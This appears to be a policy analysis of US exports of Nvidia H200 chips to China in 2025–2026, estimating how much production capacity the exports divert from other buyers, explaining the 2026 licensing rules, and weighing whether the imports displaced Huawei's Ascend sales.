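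Chips made for China displace fewer chips for other buyers if logic is the input that limits production. An H200 has one logic die and a B200 has two, so 100,000 H200s would displace only 50,000 B200s, assuming dies of similar size and yield.

| Binding input | B200s lost for 100,000 new H200s | Computing power lost for each unit China gains | Loss to the US if it would have received 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
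| HBM | 75,000 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Logic wafers | 50,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

IFP concludes that the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 made for China. This assumes that American buyers would have received every displaced B200, but IFP estimates that only about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If a quarter of those chips would have gone to other countries, the American loss exceeds China's gain if memory is the scarce input, but not if logic wafers are.

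All these figures are upper limits, since they assume that suppliers cannot expand and that every input would have gone into a B200. The loss could be greater if the inputs would have gone into some other chips. IFP estimates that when memory is scarce, each H200 displaces nearly twice its computing power in AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 times in Microsoft's Maia 200.

If Nvidia makes chips for China with capacity it has already reserved, its other customers wait longer. If it books additional capacity from suppliers that are already full, Google, Amazon, AMD or a phone maker such as Apple could get less.

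### The GAIN AI Act and the January 2026 rule

The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, would have required chipmakers to give American customers priority before exporting advanced chips to China and certain other countries. It included a fair-pricing provision to prevent companies from offering chips to Americans first but at a higher price. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025. A later proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, also addressed diversion and was still before Congress in March 2026.

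The Trump administration adopted part of the idea in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips that are below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth and were already on sale in the United States. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

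To get this treatment, an exporter must certify, with supporting data, that

- the exports will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
- the exports will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States; and
- total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped for use in the United States since its launch, measured in processing performance.

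The first two conditions cover more than accelerators. Delaying an American order for Nvidia's gaming chips could violate the first, and taking capacity from a phone processor could violate the second. But both protect only chips for use in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that an exporter could comply while taking capacity from American allies.

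The conditions may also fail to cover some diversion of memory. The first condition covers only the exporter's own orders, so it does not apply if Nvidia buys HBM that Google would have used. The second covers other companies' chips, but it refers to "foundry capacity", and memory makers are not usually called foundries because they mostly produce their own designs. IFP includes HBM when it assesses diversion under the rule, but an exporter could argue that "foundry capacity" excludes it.

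### Verifying what capacity would otherwise have made

No record shows directly what a factory would have made if it had turned down a Chinese order. Nvidia knows its own orders, but not what TSMC would have done with wafers that Nvidia gave up. TSMC and the memory makers know more, but the rule requires only the exporter to certify. The Bureau of Industry and Security can still check with these suppliers, because the rule lets it confirm certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate".

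According to IFP, officials could ask Nvidia about its stock, delivery dates, prices and backlog, and how its lead times have changed over the past two years. They could ask TSMC whether other American customers want the same wafers and packaging, and whether H200 orders are delaying the conversion of lines to 3 nm. They could also ask memory makers what share of demand they can meet.

During a general shortage, some American customer would almost always want the capacity, so under a strict reading of the condition Nvidia could probably export chips from stock but make hardly any new ones for China. CNAS concludes that exporters could not credibly meet the condition while critical suppliers were oversubscribed. Yet the government had licensed sales to many Chinese customers by March, when Huang announced that H200 production was restarting. Officials may have read the condition more loosely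 or intended the licences to cover existing stock.

The delay condition is also hard to test, because it allows for normal lead times and a shortage can make long waits normal. An American customer whose wait grows from nine months to ten may not be able to tell whether a Chinese order, a packaging problem or a larger American order caused the change. Suppliers can also respond to extra demand by raising prices, and American buyers may then order fewer chips without any order being delayed.

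Nvidia's production plans would be better evidence than general statements about scarcity. Officials could compare the plans from just before and just after a Chinese order to see which products lost wafers and memory. If the Financial Times was right about the switch to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's records from March 2026 would show what it made instead of H200s. Officials would also need TSMC's records to see what happened to other companies' chips.

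Manufacturing dates are easier to check. The inputs used in a chip finished before December 2025 can no longer go into a Blackwell, so the only remaining question is whether selling that chip to China leaves less stock for other buyers. IFP recommends that officials examine whether the roughly 250,000 H200s made in early 2026 took capacity from other buyers, because suppliers were already short when Nvidia had them made.

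### How many chips the cap allowed

The 50 percent limit is much easier to calculate, though Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales. IFP and CNAS both start from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and assume that about half were H200s.

| Source | H200s sold | Share used in the US | H200s allowed for China | Total with AMD's MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
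| IFP | About 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 | 817,000 to 1 million chips |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 | 890,000 H200-equivalents |

*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise puts the limit at up to 900,000 H200-equivalents. An error in Epoch AI's sales estimate would affect both of the similar totals from IFP and CNAS, so they are not independent confirmation. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, at least twice any of these limits.

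An H200 has the same rated arithmetic performance as an H100, so the cap allowed China roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI later estimated for Huawei's entire 2026 output. CNAS calculated that the cap could reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if the government approved every type of chip that qualified, including the H100. It also noted that the administration could change the rule or approve exports above the cap.

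The cap applies to total sales since a chip's launch, not to annual sales. It rises by one H200 for every two that Nvidia ships for use in the United States. American buyers had largely stopped buying H200s, so the cap would have risen slowly.

A limit on the number of chips exported is a poor guide to how much capacity they take from other buyers, because that depends on how many of the chips are new. With 700,000 H200s in stock, Nvidia could have filled almost 90 percent of IFP's lower limit without making any more. Making the other 87,500 would have displaced at most about 66,000 B200s if memory was the input that limited production, or about 1 percent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in 2026. Making all 787,500 new would have displaced up to 590,000 B200s, or about 10 percent. Nvidia's decision to restart production suggests that it had fewer H200s available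 than the reported stock, or wanted to keep some for other customers.

### Elastic and fixed supply

Diverting production capacity from other buyers has a smaller effect on the American lead in computing power than the exports themselves. IFP's October 2025 forecasts show this for the B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip that Nvidia had planned for China. The forecasts are in B300-equivalents. One B300-equivalent is the rated processing performance of one Nvidia B300, or about 3.8 H100s.

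IFP forecast that the supply of American-designed chips would total 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, including 4.34 million from Nvidia. It forecast that Chinese companies would make another 167,000, regardless of how many chips China imported. Of the American-designed chips that did not go to China, the United States would get 75 percent and its partners 25 percent.

Let *X* be the number of B300-equivalents that China buys or smuggles, in millions. With elastic supply, manufacturers make extra chips for China and no one else loses any. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power added in 2026 is then

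(0.75 × 6.89) / (0.167 + *X*).

With fixed supply, every chip for China comes out of what other buyers would have received, and the ratio is

0.75 × (6.89 − *X*) / (0.167 + *X*).

If China buys none of Nvidia's planned output, both formulas put the American advantage at 5.17 / 0.167, or about 31. If it buys 26 percent, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, *X* is 1.13 million. China's total then rises to 1.30 million, and the American advantage falls to 4.0 with elastic supply and 3.3 with fixed supply. The same formulas reproduce the other scenarios.

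| Forecast for 2026 | *X* (millions of B300-equivalents) | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, fixed supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Ban, China smuggles 4% of US-designed output | 0.28 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys 45% of all US-designed output | 3.10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

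The American advantage falls from 31 to 3.3 mostly because China gains computing power. China's total rises almost eightfold, from 167,000 to 1.3 million, while the American total falls by 16 percent, from 5.17 million to 4.32 million. If the United States lost those chips and China received none of them, the advantage would still be about 26. A policy that prevented all diversion but allowed the same exports would leave it at 4.0.

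The ratio is more sensitive to China's gain because China starts with so few chips. The American loss has more weight in the absolute gap between the two countries, which shrinks from 5.0 million B300-equivalents under a ban to 3.9 million with elastic supply and 3.0 million with fixed supply. China's gain accounts for 57 percent of the fall from 5.0 million to 3.0 million, and the American loss for 43 percent. An American company waiting for chips would care more about the 850,000 B300-equivalents its country loses than about the ratio.

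Diversion also matters more as exports grow. If supply is fixed, exporting 26 percent of Nvidia's output to China lowers the American total by 16 percent. Exporting 45 percent of the whole industry's output lowers the American total by 45 percent and puts China slightly ahead.

The starting ratio of 31 depends heavily on the forecast of Chinese production. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei implies a total of about 300,000 B300-equivalents for all Chinese designers, which would reduce the advantage under a ban from 31 to about 17. If exports were 26 percent of Nvidia's output, the advantage would change much less, to 3.6 with elastic supply and 3.0 with fixed supply, because China would import most of its computing power.

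These forecasts would understate the American loss if China bought newly made H200s instead of B30As. A B30A gets about as much performance from its silicon and memory as a B300, so each unit of computing power made for China takes about one unit from other buyers. Each unit supplied as H200s takes up to 1.7 units from them when memory is scarce.

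## What happened when American supply was cut and restored, 2025 to 2026

Legal sales of American data-centre accelerators to China nearly stopped in April 2025, and small numbers of H200s began arriving in August 2026. If imports displace domestic chips, Chinese makers should have gained customers after the cut and lost some once deliveries resumed. Unsold Ascend chips, falling prices or cancelled orders in autumn 2026 would be evidence of displacement.

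The test is rough because demand, smuggling and Chinese policy were changing at the same time. Output also responds slowly. If an Ascend takes eight months to make, as JP Morgan estimates, H200s delivered in August 2026 could not have changed the number of finished Ascends before about April 2027. Orders and prices can respond within weeks, so they are better evidence than output.

### The H20 in 2025

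In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed its decision in July and granted licences in August, in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for a few months, and sales did not recover when it allowed them again. Chinese regulators kept them low by questioning Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip and pressing companies not to buy it. In the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s.

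The Chinese chip designer Cambricon had revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, 1.8 billion in the second and 1.7 billion in the third. First-quarter revenue was already more than 40 times that of a year earlier, so the boom began before the licence requirement. The 60 percent rise in the second quarter may have come from H20 buyers turning to Cambricon. Few wafers started after April could have become finished chips by June, so Cambricon probably met any extra orders from stock or from chips already in production. Its revenue then stopped growing while H20s were still almost absent, as one would expect if supply limited its sales.

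Huawei's higher Ascend sales in 2025 do not show that SMIC gained orders from the H20 ban either, because Huawei had stockpiled enough TSMC dies and Korean memory to account for those sales.

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that some Chinese buyers showed little interest in the RTX 6000D in 2025 because they hoped Washington would permit a more powerful chip. Nvidia had weakened this graphics card to meet American rules. Poor sales of Nvidia's weaker chips that year therefore did not always benefit Huawei.

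### Eight months of approval without deliveries

President Trump approved H200 sales on 8 December 2025, but the first reports of deliveries to mainland China came more than eight months later. The US government caused part of the delay. It moved to case-by-case licensing in January, and from February it allowed Nvidia to export small amounts to certain Chinese customers, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. By May it had approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

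The buyers also needed Beijing's permission. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. These rules reserved inference for Huawei, whose chips do it best, and allowed H200s for training, where Chinese chips were hardest to use. Officials who wanted to import chips without displacing Chinese ones would have chosen similar rules.

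Huxiu reports that licensed H200s brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. That is less than $890 million, or at most about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. These sales came before the first reported deliveries to the mainland, so the chips may have gone to Hong Kong or elsewhere.

The approval did not obviously frighten investors in Chinese chipmakers. Biren, a Shanghai accelerator designer, raised more than $700 million when it listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, less than a month after Trump's announcement. Its shares closed 76 percent above the offer price on the first day. Such jumps often reflect a low offer price, and investors may have guessed that Beijing would keep most H200s out, so the listing is weak evidence of how investors would react to open imports. SMIC's nearly full production lines in mid-2026 are also weak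 evidence, because its accounts do not separate accelerators from other chips.

### Deliveries from August 2026

ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips and reported that most had to stay outside the mainland. The companies were to keep these in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

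By early November, some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. H200s in a warehouse add nothing to Chinese computing power, but Huawei could still lose orders if their owners expect to use them soon and put off buying Ascends.

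There was little sign of that. On 28 August, a week after the first reports of deliveries, Liang reported that the Ascend 910C had sold out. Taken alone, this is ambiguous. The 910C could have sold out because few were left, since Huawei makes it with a shrinking stock of foreign memory and was replacing it with the 950.

Prices for the newer chips are more informative. According to a Reuters report of 10 September, cited by Huxiu, quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT had reached more than 250,000 yuan, 20 to 50 percent higher than two months before. The 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Cambricon had also adjusted its quoted prices. Higher HBM prices explain part of the increase, so not all of it reflects demand. But Huawei would have struggled to pass on the higher cost if its customers had been leaving for Nvidia.

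Huawei itself has also described a shortage. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that in September Huawei put off a wider launch abroad because it could not meet Chinese demand. The following month, Eric Xu said that Ascend supply was still far short of what Chinese customers wanted and urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. He added that few 950PRs had reached the market. Huawei was still testing its 950DT supernodes and expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year.

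ByteDance bought American H200s but evidently did not treat them as a reason to stop buying Chinese chips. Reuters' sources said Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese designer, had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and had handed over some it had meant to use itself. That is about ten times the 10,000 H200s that several large internet companies each received, though Iluvatar's chips are probably much less powerful.

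Huawei also had enough, or nearly enough, phone chips. Huxiu quotes Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, telling foreign journalists on 29 September that China's advanced chip capacity could not keep up with demand. Yu said that supply was tight but could broadly cover Huawei's current phone shipments. If H200s had displaced some Ascends that autumn, Huawei would therefore have had more reason to use the freed wafers for other accelerators than for phones. But Yu was describing existing plans, which Huawei may have kept modest because it knew wafers were scarce.

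### How large the imports were

Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

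The $2.4 billion in revenue would pay for about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the price Nvidia reportedly asked Chinese buyers to pay but has not confirmed. It would pay for 126,000 at $19,000, which some other customers reportedly paid, and 71,000 at $34,000, the highest price in American listings. If the revenue includes other server parts, the number of chips was lower.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents, an average of 220,000 a quarter, so the H200 sales equalled about 40 percent of Huawei's quarterly output. The share could be much higher if Xu was right that few 950PRs had reached the market by October. Huawei's computing power that quarter would then have come mostly from 910Cs, which Epoch AI estimates at an average of only 85,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and Nvidia might have sold China about as much computing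 power as Huawei did.

The table compares the H200 figures with Huawei's output for the whole year.

| | H200s | Share of Huawei's estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales, quarter to 26 July | Under 33,000 | Under 4% |
| Licensed sales, quarter to 25 October | About 89,000 | 10% |
| Reported limit on Beijing's approvals | Under 200,000 | Under 23% |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | 68% |
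| Chinese orders reported by January | Over 2 million | Over 227% |

The reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly five times the licensed sales in both quarters combined. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number. Nvidia could have supplied that many, since it reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made more in early 2026.

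Sales are also a poor measure of what reached the mainland. If five companies had each received 10,000 chips by November, they had brought in about 50,000 H100-equivalents, less than 6 percent of Huawei's output for the year.

Even if all 89,000 chips had displaced Ascend 910Cs, this would have freed little capacity. They would have replaced about 117,000 910Cs, which take about 9,800 logic wafers to make at a 30 percent yield. That is one sixth of a month's production if SMIC starts 60,000 advanced wafers a month.

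### Displacement under a quota

Huawei still had a queue of customers in autumn 2026, so for the imports that Beijing allowed, *d* was probably close to zero.

That result cannot be applied to large, unrestricted sales, because Beijing never permitted them. It kept the number of H200s small and steered them towards training, so its limits would have prevented most displacement even if Chinese buyers strongly preferred Nvidia. Approving the whole Hong Kong stock would have brought in almost seven times as many chips as Nvidia sold in the quarter to October. Huawei's backlog might have been large enough to make up for losing orders for 89,000 H100-equivalents, but not for 600,000.

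Unofficial prices give some idea of how tightly the two governments restricted supply. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $115,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while the licensed price for the chip alone was about $27,000. Buyers would clearly have taken many more H200s at the licensed price, but the price gap does not show how many of those purchases would have replaced Ascends.

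Orders for another Nvidia product are a better indication of what Chinese companies would buy if Beijing let them. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that by October the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, and all Chinese customers together had ordered more than 6 million. The RTX PRO 5500 is a graphics card for professional computers that costs about $11,400 and needs no special permission from Washington.

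According to Stan, the companies mainly want the cards for inference, so the cards compete with Huawei's chips more directly than H200s bought for training. The three companies' orders are worth almost three times the $12 billion that Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026. Nobody knows whether the buyers would cancel their Ascend orders if the cards arrived, so both supporters and opponents of American sales can explain the demand. Supporters could cite it as proof that Chinese developers prefer even a workstation card from Nvidia, while opponents could reply that companies which can't get enough Ascends will order anything that runs their models.

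Few of the 6 million cards ordered will arrive soon. Nvidia told partners that they might receive 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a report that puts the share at 1 percent. These estimates range from 60,000 to 600,000 cards. With rationing this severe, the orders probably overstate real demand.

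### Other changes that affect the comparison

Rising demand could have hidden some displacement of Chinese chips by imports. Suppose a Chinese maker's orders would have grown by 100,000 chips in a year without imports but grew by only 60,000 with them. The maker would have lost orders for 40,000 chips even though its total orders rose. Chinese use of AI was growing quickly in both 2025 and 2026, so Cambricon's revenue in 2025 and Huawei's in 2026 don't show what each would have earned under a different American policy.

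Because of smuggling, supply changed less than legal sales did. Some buyers kept getting Nvidia chips when legal sales stopped, and some of the licensed H200s may have replaced smuggled ones. But the price of H200 servers tripled, which suggests that smugglers could not bring in nearly enough to meet demand, even after the first licensed deliveries.

Stockpiles delay the effects of a supply cut. A Chinese company that had bought H20s ahead of the April 2025 rule could postpone its move to Ascends, which would have weakened any link between the ban and Chinese factories' orders that year. The H200s in Hong Kong could have a similar effect in 2027, because they can reach buyers long after Nvidia stops shipping them.

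### Chinese computing abroad and the November 2026 rule

The Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent or own in other countries reduce their need for both H200s and Ascends at home. These overseas chips also raise *s*, the share of imports that replaces smuggled or rented American chips.

A US rule to restrict this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop Chinese and other restricted users from getting around the limits on shipments by using data centres in third countries.

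According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. It treats foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies as Chinese.

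The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 16,000 (2,000 × 8), so the limit is about 750 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster among several buildings. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

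The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain conditions. The government chose these five countries because of the risk that buyers would divert the chips.

If the rule works, Chinese companies will lose some of the computing power they rent abroad and will want more chips at home. That would lengthen Huawei's queue and make later imports less likely to displace Ascends. H200 imports would also have less rented computing power to replace, so *s* would fall and the same number of H200s would add more to China's total than before the rule.

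A separate part of the rule affects Chinese designers by giving foreign foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not a controlled data-centre chip. The limits depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. Chinese designers who can no longer use a foreign foundry may turn to SMIC, which would increase competition for any wafers freed up by imports.

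### Nvidia's halt

On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. According to AsiaOne, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's sales forecast for the next quarter included none of these chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

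One plausible reason for the halt is that Beijing refused to let in large numbers of chips, so Nvidia had little to gain by adding to the 600,000 that customers could not collect. Another is Nvidia's backlog of orders for newer chips. Kress did not say that the American rule caused the halt, though the timing might suggest it.

If H200s had been taking customers from Huawei, some of those customers should return after the halt, and Ascend prices should rise faster than memory costs. The Hong Kong stock complicates this test too, because Beijing could approve more of those chips and imports would then increase after Nvidia had stopped shipping.

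Chinese factories had too little time to change what they produce in the less than three weeks between Kress's announcement and early December. Huawei still launched its overseas Ascend 950 rentals on 30 November, so it was not keeping every chip for Chinese companies that had lost access to the H200, though it had probably planned the launch before the halt. Chinese buyers also had a reason to delay any return to Huawei, because Nvidia had promised them RTX PRO 5500 samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027.
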